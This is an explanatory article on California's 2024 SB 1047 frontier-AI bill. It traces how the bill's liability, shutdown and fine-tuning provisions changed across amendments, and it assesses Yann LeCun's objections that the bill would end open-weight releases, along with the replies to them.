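# Yann LeCun's claims about liability under California's SB 1047, and the replies to them

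## What was SB 1047, and who was arguing about it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and allowed the state's Attorney General to sue those who did not. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Much of the public argument was about liability, meaning legal responsibility for a harm. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said the bill would make it too risky to release models openly and would also hurt academic research and start-ups.

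### The bill and its course

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill and introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth movement Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in California means that they promoted it from outside the legislature. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, justified acting in one state on the grounds that Congress was paralysed and President Biden's executive order on AI might not last.

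The bill dealt only with "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable severity. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, meaning that someone else carried it out with the model's help. The bill did not cover deepfakes or algorithmic discrimination. Wiener told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that other California bills dealt with these and that one bill could not do everything.

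No model at the time was large enough for the bill to apply. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced existing models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to be covered. Both sides were therefore arguing about how the law would affect models that nobody had built yet, which helps to explain why they read the same provisions so differently.

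The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. It then changed a good deal in the committees of the Assembly, the lower house. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions between the original and the final text. The last two date from 19 and 22 August, when Wiener, among other changes, softened the legal standard that developers had to meet. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. (Some accounts from those days have slightly lower counts, such as 41 to 9 in the Assembly.) Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

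In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. A model made by further training a covered model also counted if that training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Whoever did the training was the "developer" and carried the duties. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety plan. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026,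 each developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit. Developers had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General could enforce these duties by civil suit, which could lead to money judgments and court orders but not prison.

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and included plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups. A state agency could have changed the operation counts from 2027 onward, but it could not have lowered the $100 million floor, which matters for the claims about small companies.

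### LeCun, Wiener and the camps

LeCun is one of the founders of modern AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's systems. The three have since come to disagree about AI's risks, and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, described LeCun as the only one of them who is not deeply concerned.

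LeCun was at Meta when it began releasing its Llama models for anyone to download, and he became a strong advocate of such releases. Meta therefore had a direct interest in the outcome of the debate over SB 1047, but that may not explain his position. He left at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs. TechCentral.ie reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) that AMI Labs also follows the open-source approach. He was still criticising closed American models in June 2026.

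Hinton and Bengio backed the bill from the day Wiener announced it. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth", and Bengio thought the bill was a practical way to get powerful models tested. Their support mattered a lot in the public argument because it put two of the three prize-winners on Wiener's side. It is weaker evidence about liability, since all three are computer scientists and their prize gives them no special authority on how a California court would apply the words "reasonable care".

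Wiener told Goldman that SB 1047 was a "light touch, basic safety bill." According to CalMatters (2024), he said its purpose was to write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other leaders. The fight over the bill does not seem to have hurt him with voters. In November 2026 he won the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi will vacate in January (Torrez and Seldon, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, 2026). Pelosi had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, and according to CBS News (*San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026), she endorsed Wiener's opponent.

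Both sides included people from inside and outside the technology industry. Elon Musk supported the bill, though he called the decision a tough one, and so did the editorial board of the *Los Angeles Times*. The bill's opponents included Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and two prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li. Several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it, including Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren, and Pelosi. OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

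Some participants fit in neither camp. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in June that this kind of regulation was premature. On 21 August, after Wiener had amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but he did not endorse it. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told Goldman that he agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable. But he complained that the bill's drafters misunderstood who trains large models, since public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers may train them too, not just big companies.

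Others had objected to the bill on grounds of liability before LeCun did. In April 2024, while the bill was still in its first Senate committees, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that a developer could be held responsible for failing to predict and prevent every harmful use of its model by others (CalChamber, 2024). By July, Goldman found the same fear widespread among opponents, who worried that because the bill regulated models and not their uses, a developer might be held responsible for what customers did with a model or how they altered it. Other critics thought the bill's premise was far-fetched. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* in *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024).

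### Negligence, strict liability and what a court can order

Most of the argument about liability used ideas from the law of negligence, which covers harm caused by carelessness. A person who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Suppose a restaurant owner mops the floor and puts out no warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. The owner had a duty to take reasonable care for customers' safety, and leaving the wet floor unmarked breached it. The wet floor caused the fall, and the broken wrist is the damage. The claim fails if duty, breach, causation or damage is missing. A customer who slips but isn't hurt has nothing to recover, however careless the owner was. If the owner had put out a clear sign and the customer ran past it, the customer would have trouble showing a breach, because reasonable care means doing what a sensible person would do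 in the same position, not preventing every accident. LawShelf, a legal education site, describes reasonable care as a duty that everyone in society owes in all their dealings, so a developer of AI models would owe it even if SB 1047 had never existed.

Causation is harder to establish when a second person comes between the careless act and the harm. LibreTexts' *Negligence*, a college textbook chapter, gives an example. A driver, David, hits a pedestrian, Sarah. While an ambulance is taking her to hospital, another driver, Kevin, who has neglected his faulty brakes for years, crashes into it. Sarah dies of her injuries from the second collision. She would not have been in the ambulance if David had not hit her, but the law also requires a close enough connection between the careless act and the harm, which lawyers call proximate cause. This depends largely on whether somebody in David's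 position could have foreseen what followed. The developer of a model that a criminal uses in an attack is in a position a little like David's. The comparison is imperfect because the criminal acts on purpose and Kevin did not, and courts are generally slower to blame the first person for someone else's deliberate wrong.

Under strict liability, someone can be liable for harm even if they were not careless. In California, for example, the owner of a dog that bites somebody in a public place has to pay for the injury even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and the owner had no reason to expect it. The final version of SB 1047 used reasonable care, the standard from the restaurant example, rather than strict liability, so a developer who had been careful could in principle defend itself even after a catastrophe. But nobody could be sure in 2024 what a court would regard as careful in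 such a new field.

What a court can do to a losing defendant also varies, and the differences matter for the size of the threat. Take the restaurant again, this time with a filthy kitchen:

- A *civil penalty* is money that the owner pays to the state for breaking the rules.
- *Damages* are money for the loss itself, such as the hospital bill of a diner who got food poisoning.
- An *injunction* is an order to do something or to stop, for instance to close the kitchen until it is clean. A court can often grant one before anybody falls ill.

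The Attorney General could have asked for all three under SB 1047. For a first violation, the penalty could have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later one, up to 30 per cent. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million and then $60 million. These penalties would have applied only where the violation had led to death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. Damages had no such limit, so a catastrophe that did $500 million of harm could have cost a developer far more than the penalty. Courts could also have awarded punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

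An ordinary negligence claim requires that someone has suffered damage. SB 1047 would have gone further by allowing injunctions without that condition, so the Attorney General could have gone to court over a missing safety plan even if no one had been harmed.

### Open weights and fine-tuning

The kind of AI model at issue is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

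Many companies keep the file of weights to themselves and run the model on their own computers, answering users' questions over the internet. They can then watch for abuse, close an account, fix a fault or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file instead, so people can run the model on their own machines, study it and build on it without asking permission. LeCun and many others call this "open source", although strictly that term implies more than the weights alone.

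The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw advantages in both open and closed models. Outsiders can inspect an open model, but they can also easily alter it, including for bad purposes. A closed model is harder to abuse, but independent experts cannot inspect it.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot in practice undo its publication. It can delete its own copy, ask websites to take the file down, forbid certain uses in a licence and release a safer version, but other people still have the copies they saved. Those copies run without any connection to the developer, which may not know they exist, and people can pass them on indefinitely. A car maker that discovers faulty brakes can recall the cars by writing to their registered owners, but the developer has no such list of who holds its model.

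People who download a model can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on additional data to adjust its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes so that it summarises them better. Someone else can fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Fine-tuning may need very little data to change a model's behaviour. According to leaked specifications that the committee cited but warned might not be reliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). The committee compared this with OpenAI's own guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the original data. The comparison shows that a model can move away from what its developer tested at trivial cost. It does not show that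 fine-tuning makes a safe model catastrophic, because a change in behaviour is a long way from a new ability to build weapons.

This was a problem for the bill because legal responsibility for a model passed to the person who fine-tuned it only if the fine-tuning used computing power above a high threshold. The June version set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model covered. Below the threshold, the altered copy was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer kept some duties for it. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of changes. Its solution was to let regulators adjust the threshold from 2027 as evidence came in.

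The bill's shutdown requirement made more allowance for open release than its duty to take reasonable care did. Developers had to be able to shut down only the models and derivatives they controlled, and the committee assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". The duty to take reasonable care covered derivatives in general, including copies the developer no longer controlled, and a developer who published weights would have had to meet it before publication, while the weights could still be withheld.

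## What did LeCun say about the bill, and when?

LeCun argued against SB 1047 mostly in short posts on X (formerly Twitter) between June and September 2024. His main claim was that the bill would end the open release of AI models and leave the start-ups and university researchers who depended on them with nothing to work with. He wrote less about what particular provisions meant, and tended to point to other critics, including Andrew Ng, for that. In September he said the bill's supporters misjudged how fast AI was moving.

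### An older rule: applications, not technology

LeCun had expressed the idea behind many of these posts before the bill existed. In July 2021, he told the news agency AFP that he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*. He was sceptical of the AI rules the European Union had recently proposed, though less harsh than Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who called them a disaster.

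Suppose a bank uses a general language model to help decide who gets loans, and a hospital uses the same model to summarise patients' notes. Under LeCun's rule, the state would regulate lending and medical software, and the bank and the hospital would have to comply. The company that trained the model would have no special duties just for having trained it. SB 1047 instead gave the developer duties based on the computing power and money that went into training, before anyone had decided what the model was for.

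LeCun was right that the bill regulated a technology, and its supporters had no reason to deny it. They could reply that his rule of regulating only applications leaves a gap, because someone who asks a general model for help with a biological weapon is not running a regulated application and is unlikely to obey the rules for one. The main disagreement is over whether the developer should then carry some of the responsibility, and the distinction between applications and technology does not settle it.

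LeCun stated the rule in the 2021 interview, before Meta released its first Llama model in 2023, so he did not invent it to protect Llama from a Californian bill. He already worked for Meta in 2021, so self-interest may still have played a part. His position had hardened by 2024. In 2021 he was "generally in favour" of one kind of regulation, which left room for exceptions, but in June 2024 he wrote that the other kind would end innovation.

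### The posts of June to September 2024

The table lists his main statements in chronological order, with the version of the bill current at the time. The last column classifies each statement as a reading (a claim about what the bill's text required), a prediction (a claim about what would happen if it became law), or a judgment (a view of how dangerous AI is or soon will be).

| Date (2024) | Statement | Version of the bill | Kind |
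|---|---|---|---|
| June | Regulating basic technology "will put an end to innovation" | Early June text, "reasonable assurance" | Prediction, based on a reading |
| June | Does the bill "spell the end of the Californian technology industry?" | Early June text, "reasonable assurance" | Prediction, put as a question |
| Probably June, mid-August at the latest | Without open-source AI there would be no AI start-ups and no academic research on large models, but "Meta will be fine" | A text with "reasonable assurance" | Prediction |
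| 12 July | Ng's argument is excellent, and the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" | Early July text, "reasonable assurance" | Reading taken from Ng, and a prediction |
| Early August | Post on Fei-Fei Li's opposition to the bill | Early July text, "reasonable assurance" | Reading and prediction taken from Li |
| Mid-August | A letter from members of Congress states his main concerns | Early July text, with softer wording announced on 15 August | Readings and predictions taken from the letter |
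| 11 September | Supporters have a "distorted view" of what AI will soon be able to do | Enrolled text, "reasonable care" | Judgment |

LeCun made all but the last of these statements before the new wording was published, or just as Wiener was announcing it. It would be unfair to fault his June posts for ignoring a standard that Wiener adopted in August, or to use them as evidence about the bill that reached Newsom.

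In *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked*, Vox journalist Piper (2024) quoted the sentence about basic technology from a post in which LeCun denounced the bill. Piper added that LeCun had also shared other people's posts, including one saying the bill would probably destroy California's history of innovation. Sharing a post is weaker evidence of what someone believes than writing one.

The same caution applies to the line about the end of the Californian technology industry. Lovely (2024) opened *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* with it and presented it as LeCun's own question. Piper wrote that LeCun "wondered aloud", but the same sentence also covered posts he had shared, which leaves some doubt about who first wrote the words. The line shows how alarmed he was, but because it is a question, it can't be checked later as a forecast could.

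The post about start-ups and academics is more useful because it contains an argument. Lovely quoted it without a date. LeCun ended it with "Seems pretty apocalyptic to me", which reads like a reply to someone who had accused the bill's critics of exaggerating. Piper had called such comments "apocalyptic" in a June article, so LeCun may have been answering that article, but this is a guess.

The argument has several steps, and LeCun left the first ones unstated:

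1. The bill makes the developer of a large open-weight model answerable for what other people do with it.
2. Companies such as Meta therefore stop releasing their largest models.
3. Start-ups and universities cannot afford to train such models themselves, so they lose access to them.
4. The start-ups fail, and academic research on large models ends.

The first step is an interpretation of the law, and the others are predictions. LeCun's post starts at the third step, with the words "Without open-source AI", so a reader who doubts that the bill would have stopped open release can accept everything he wrote there and still support the bill.

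The wording is also broader than the argument supports. SB 1047 would not have removed models that were already public or applied to new ones trained below its thresholds, so start-ups and academics would at most have lost access to the largest future models. That could have been a serious loss, particularly if the gap between covered models and the rest grew, but a much smaller one than losing open-source AI altogether.

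LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill, and by writing "Meta will be fine" he was also saying that others would bear the cost. It is plausible that Meta would have survived the bill, since it could have afforded the testing and the lawyers, but this does not show that it had nothing at stake.

None of these quotations mentions liability. Goldman's *Fortune* article listed LeCun among the bill's critics, but attributed the fear of liability to opponents in general. A more direct statement attributed to LeCun, from June 2024, was roughly that making developers liable for bad uses would stop the development of technology. Neither Piper nor Lovely quoted it. His views on liability are therefore easier to establish from the arguments he endorsed, starting with Ng's.

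*Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces a post of 12 July in which LeCun called the bill "ignominious" and said it would also slow down or stop innovation in AI. The post linked to what he called an excellent argument by Ng, probably the letter *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. The letter described the bill as an attack on open source and, more broadly, on innovation in AI, and LeCun's post named the same two harms in the same order. Ng shared LeCun's rule about applications and compared the developer of a model to the maker of an electric motor that someone else puts in a bomb. It seems reasonable to credit LeCun with that general view of liability, but not with every legal detail in Ng's letter, since people often praise an argument without checking all of it.

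In August LeCun again pointed to other people's objections. He posted about the opposition of Li, who had written that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate open-source developers. In the middle of the month he said that a letter to Newsom from eight Democratic members of Congress stated his main concerns, including the one about open source. House Science Committee Democrats listed those eight members in their own letter to the Assembly's speaker. The letter to Newsom is dated 15 August, the same day that Wiener announced his change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, so the members of Congress were presumably responding to the older standard.

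On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and similar firms sent Newsom a letter asking him to sign the bill. They warned of "severe risks", such as easier access to biological weapons. Hinton endorsed the letter, and LeCun replied in a post a day later. VentureBeat reported that he attributed the supporters' "distorted view" to inexperience, naivety about "how difficult the next steps in AI will be", and overestimates of their employers' lead.

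This explanation may fit some of the employees who signed. It doesn't fit Bengio, or Hinton, who was very experienced and had left Google the year before. Explaining why people hold a belief is also not evidence that the belief is false. The substantive part of the post is its forecast that progress would be slower and harder than people in the leading companies expected.

### How to test each kind of claim

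One can test a reading of the bill against the text that was current on the day LeCun made or endorsed it. Some readings have a definite answer. For instance, whether the bill covered a university that spent $5 million on training a model depends on published thresholds. Other readings depend on how a court would have understood a phrase such as "reasonable care" or "materially enable", which no court had to decide because the bill was vetoed. For those, the best available evidence is how courts treat the same or similar words elsewhere.

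The bill was also easy to misread. Until June it contained an exemption that let developers skip most duties for models they had judged safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wanted a stronger bill, said in *AI #69* (2024) that he seemed to be one of about five people who understood it. Others kept mistaking the exemption for a requirement, and Wiener removed it. Earlier that month, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz had complained that "hyperbolic false claims" had helped bully Wiener into weakening the bill. His two posts suggest that some critics got the bill wrong and that its drafting made this easy, so a computer scientist's mistaken reading in June 2024 is not good evidence of bad faith.

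The predictions can't be tested directly because SB 1047 never took effect. Supporters made untested predictions too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Lovely that passing the bill would not stifle progress as critics had warned. Readers can still check whether the bill's text contained the mechanism behind a prediction, who would have had to comply, and how companies behaved under similar laws that did pass.

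LeCun wrote that start-ups would "just die" and that innovation would end. Evidence that companies would have released somewhat fewer large models, or released them later, would support a weaker claim than his. Piper, who thought the bill's requirements reasonable, accepted something like the weaker claim. She wrote that the bill would discourage companies from publishing models they thought might be capable of causing mass casualties, but she was confident that talk of the end of the state's technology industry would "age poorly".

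Judgments about AI risk depend on what AI can do, so they can be tested over time as new models are released, but not by reading the bill more closely. Expert opinion couldn't settle the matter in 2024 either, because surveys repeatedly found researchers split almost in half over whether powerful AI could be catastrophic, as Piper noted. She said that if she had agreed with the sceptical half, she would have opposed the bill as a pointless burden.

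Piper also saw a conflict between LeCun's judgment of the bill and his predictions. She reported that one of his main objections was that the bill dealt with science-fiction risks. But if such catastrophes never happen, nobody can sue over them, and it's hard to see how liability for them could destroy an industry. On this view, the bill would have been a waste of time and an embarrassment to its authors, but not much worse.

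This is a good objection to the most extreme predictions, but a weaker one to the claim about open release. The bill's routine duties and the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction did not depend on a disaster. LeCun also would not have been the person deciding whether to publish a model. A company's lawyers and directors might have held one back for fear of a lawsuit, even if its chief scientist was certain it was harmless. So LeCun could consistently believe both that the risks were imaginary and that the law would change what companies did.

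Piper thought a model capable of causing mass casualties probably shouldn't be released openly at all. Someone who agrees with her can accept LeCun's prediction for such models and count it in the bill's favour. That person would still need to know whether the bill would also have deterred companies from releasing harmless models.

### Who answered him

Wiener does not seem to have replied to LeCun by name, but he answered others who were making the same claims. He wrote to AI developers in general in May, to investors in July and to Representative Zoe Lofgren in August, and Piper interviewed him about the bill's critics in July. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that he told a sceptical audience at Y Combinator, "I support open source", and said he did not want to shut it down. *Setting the Record Straight* is perhaps the closest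 the bill's side came to replying to LeCun, because it answered the congressional letter he had adopted. It called the letter's suggestion that the bill would slow open-source innovation "inaccurate" and said the bill contained provisions to protect open source.

Because these replies had other targets, they don't always address LeCun's argument. Wiener's usual answer about start-ups was that only large laboratories would spend $100 million on training a model. This is a strong reply to the claim that the bill would regulate small companies directly, but LeCun's post said that start-ups would suffer because a large company would stop giving its models away. To answer that, Wiener had to show that a company like Meta could keep publishing its largest models without taking on an unreasonable legal risk.

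## How did the liability provisions change during 2024?

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024. Most of the changes affecting liability reduced what a developer stood to lose, though a few increased it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the version the Senate passed, dated 16 May, and amended versions from 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The enrolled text, dated 3 September, kept the wording of 22 August.

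Early versions of the bill exempted developers from most of its duties if they could rule out that their model had a "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to cause a catastrophe that would be much harder to cause without it.

| | 7 February (introduced) | 16 May (passed by the Senate) | 5 June | 20 June and 3 July (Assembly committees) | 3 September (enrolled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
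| Who is covered | Developers of models with over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Same | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same, plus anyone who fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
| Standard of care | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or follow a safety plan | Same | "Reasonable assurance" that there is none, or follow a safety plan | "Reasonable assurance", with no exemption | "Reasonable care" |
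| Responsibility for modified copies | Original developer, without limit | Same | Original developer, up to 25% of the original computing power | Original developer, below 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, with a $10 million condition added |
| Shutdown | All copies held by any "person" | Same | Copies held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator | Derivatives only if the developer controls them | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
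| What triggers a penalty | Any violation | Any violation | Any violation | Any violation | A violation that causes harm or an imminent threat |
| Criminal exposure | Perjury, for a false safety determination | Perjury, also for a false yearly certificate | Same | Perjury, for a false certificate | No new crime |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Same | Same | The Division, under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |

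### The $100 million floor

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform about as well as one trained at that scale. It set no minimum training cost.

This was a problem for small companies because computing gets cheaper. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and that the price halves every two years. By 2030 the same training would cost $12.5 million, and better methods might reach the same performance for less. A start-up could then have come under the bill just by matching a six-year-old frontier model.

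Shortly before the June amendments, Wiener promised at a town hall that the bill would cover only models that cost at least $100 million to train, as the AI newsletter Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The 5 June text added that minimum and dropped the performance test.

The $100 million cost floor mattered more to most companies than any later change, because a developer below it had no duties under the bill and so the standard of care didn't apply to it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that models of 10^26 operations might one day cost less than $100 million and still be dangerous, in which case the legislature might have to change the law. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that supporters of regulation thought the floor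 weakened the bill.

### The defect in the May version

The version the Senate passed had a more serious fault. It made the original developer responsible for "derivative models" but set no limit on how much someone could change a model before it stopped being a derivative. It excluded only models trained entirely independently.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Another laboratory downloads them and trains the model further with 10^27 operations, ten times as many. Under the May text, the result would still have been a derivative because the second laboratory started from the original company's weights. The original company's duties before release would have included reasonable safeguards to stop people from using derivatives to cause a critical harm, even though it could not have known what a stranger would do with ten times its computing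 power.

The exemption for safe models did not solve this. To qualify, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability while allowing for "posttraining modifications", which included any amount of further training. In *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a supporter of the bill asked whether training a model for ten times longer would count as one. If it did, a developer could exclude almost nothing.

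The same gap also left some developers with too little responsibility. The bill put its main duties on the developer of the original model, so the second laboratory in the example could have argued that it had almost none. The Assembly committee noticed that a developer could avoid those duties even more simply, by copying its own model onto other hardware and calling the copy a derivative. The rule overburdened careful developers and excused careless ones, which was plainly a drafting mistake. According to the LessWrong post, courts would probably reach sensible results anyway, but that would have done little to reassure a company deciding whether to publish its weights.

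The post proposed that a model should no longer count as a derivative once someone had added more than 25 per cent to the computing power or the cost. The 5 June text adopted a 25 per cent limit for computing power only. It is unclear whether Wiener's staff took the figure from the post. Developers who let others fine-tune their models also had to give those users enough information to tell whether they had passed the limit.

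Two weeks later the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. This made little difference for a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, since 25 per cent would have been 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with ten times as many, the percentage rule would have kept the original developer responsible until someone added 2.5 × 10^26 operations, while the fixed rule transferred responsibility to whoever fine-tuned it at 3 × 10^25, or 3 per cent of the original training. The fixed rule therefore helped the developers of the largest models most. The committee's text also stated that a model fine-tuned above the threshold was itself a covered model, and that whoever fine-tuned it was its developer.

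### Shutdown

The February and May versions defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying which person. Read literally, this included copies on strangers' machines, which the developer of an open-weight model could not switch off. A developer could avoid the requirement by showing that its model had no hazardous capability, but for other models the open-source community's complaint was a fair reading of the text.

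The 5 June amendments limited the definition to machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. They also excluded models that people had obtained under certain licences, in wording that the California Chamber of Commerce called "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The Assembly committee then rewrote the definition so that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, and did not have to stop derivatives outside its control. Because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, this exemption also covered weights that other people had downloaded. The enrolled text removed a remaining ambiguity by adding the words "controlled by a developer" to the line about covered models themselves.

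### The end of the limited duty exemption

The exemption began in February as a "positive safety determination". The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer could claim it before training by showing that the planned model would be weaker than one already known to be safe. The developer could also train the model under precautions first, then claim the exemption if tests found nothing dangerous.

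The Chamber of Commerce overstated the problem when it called this a catch-22 in which a developer had to test a model before it was allowed to train it. A developer that could not claim the exemption in advance could still go ahead if it followed the safety duties and no unreasonable risk remained. But it was odd to ask a developer to certify the abilities of a model that did not yet exist, and the Assembly committee accepted that part of the complaint. The committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some models completely from a bill that treated all models of that size as potentially risky.

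CalMatters' transcript of the committee's June hearing shows Wiener accepting the removal of the exemption. Developers no longer had to make a sworn prediction about an untrained model, but they also could no longer exempt their models from the bill. The LessWrong post had predicted that the exemption would apply often, since the first models above the threshold would probably not be dangerous. Its author later added that removing the exemption made the bill more expensive without making anyone safer.

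The committee also changed the bill to prohibit developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Earlier versions had used the word "refrain", which the committee feared might mean only that developers should try not to release one. Another change made outside audits compulsory from 2028, a date that the August amendments brought forward to 2026.

### From assurance to care

The 5 June text had already softened the test for the exemption. Instead of reasonably excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability, developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that there was none. The text stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, but did not specify what would be enough.

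The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. The change would matter if, for example, a developer tested a model using every method known at the time and released it, and a year later somebody discovered a dangerous ability that no laboratory had thought to look for. Under the older standard, the Attorney General could have argued that the safety plan had failed to provide the required assurance. Under reasonable care, the developer could answer that it had done what a sensible developer would do.

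The new standard probably added little to what negligence law already required of developers, at least once harm had happened. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version of the bill, had listed the duty of ordinary care under existing California law.

The enrolled text listed four things for a court to consider:

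- the quality of the developer's safety plan
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

None of the factors was conclusive. The February bill had already told the new regulator to draft model jury instructions using similar factors. The August amendments put the factors into the law itself, where a developer could rely on them.

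It is hard to say how much the new wording would have changed the outcome of a case. From February to September, the bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. A developer that breached the duty of care would often have breached that rule too.

### Penalties and perjury

The February bill allowed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation of any kind. A developer could therefore have faced a penalty of millions of dollars for skipping a yearly review, even if nobody was hurt. The enrolled text limited these penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and based them on the cost of computing power alone.

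The February version of the bill required harm or an imminent threat for injunctions but not for penalties. The enrolled text reversed this, requiring it for penalties but not for injunctions. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that ordinary Californian law already reserved injunctions for conduct that threatened irreparable injury. The August text also stopped naming full shutdown and deletion of a model as remedies, although a court could still have granted "any other relief" it thought appropriate.

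The perjury clause caused more alarm than its legal effect justified. In February it applied to a developer's certificate that its model was safe enough to be exempt from the main duties. From April it also applied to the yearly certificate of compliance, which the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. The law firm Orrick (2024) was still warning about the clause in July, when the bill required developers to file a sworn certificate within 30 days of first making a model available.

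Perjury means swearing to something one knows is false, so an executive who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. But the certificate had to estimate what harms a model might cause and how far the safety plan might fall short. Executives understandably did not want to swear to such estimates, especially when a prosecutor might read them after a disaster.

After the August amendments, the bill still required a yearly statement signed by a senior executive, but no longer under oath. Calvin wrote that the bill now created no new criminal liability, and that existing law against submitting false documents to public agencies would apply instead.

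### The $10 million rule for fine-tuning

The same amendments protected people who fine-tune models made by others. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have had no duties as a developer, and no agency could have changed that figure. Calvin added that other people's spending would not count toward the threshold. This mattered because someone who downloads an open model may not know how much others have already fine-tuned it.

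The drafters seem to have made a mistake when they added the $10 million figure. The enrolled text defined a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Under the literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 was not a derivative, so the original developer's duties for derivatives did not extend to it, even though cheap fine-tuning is the most likely way for someone to remove a model's safeguards.

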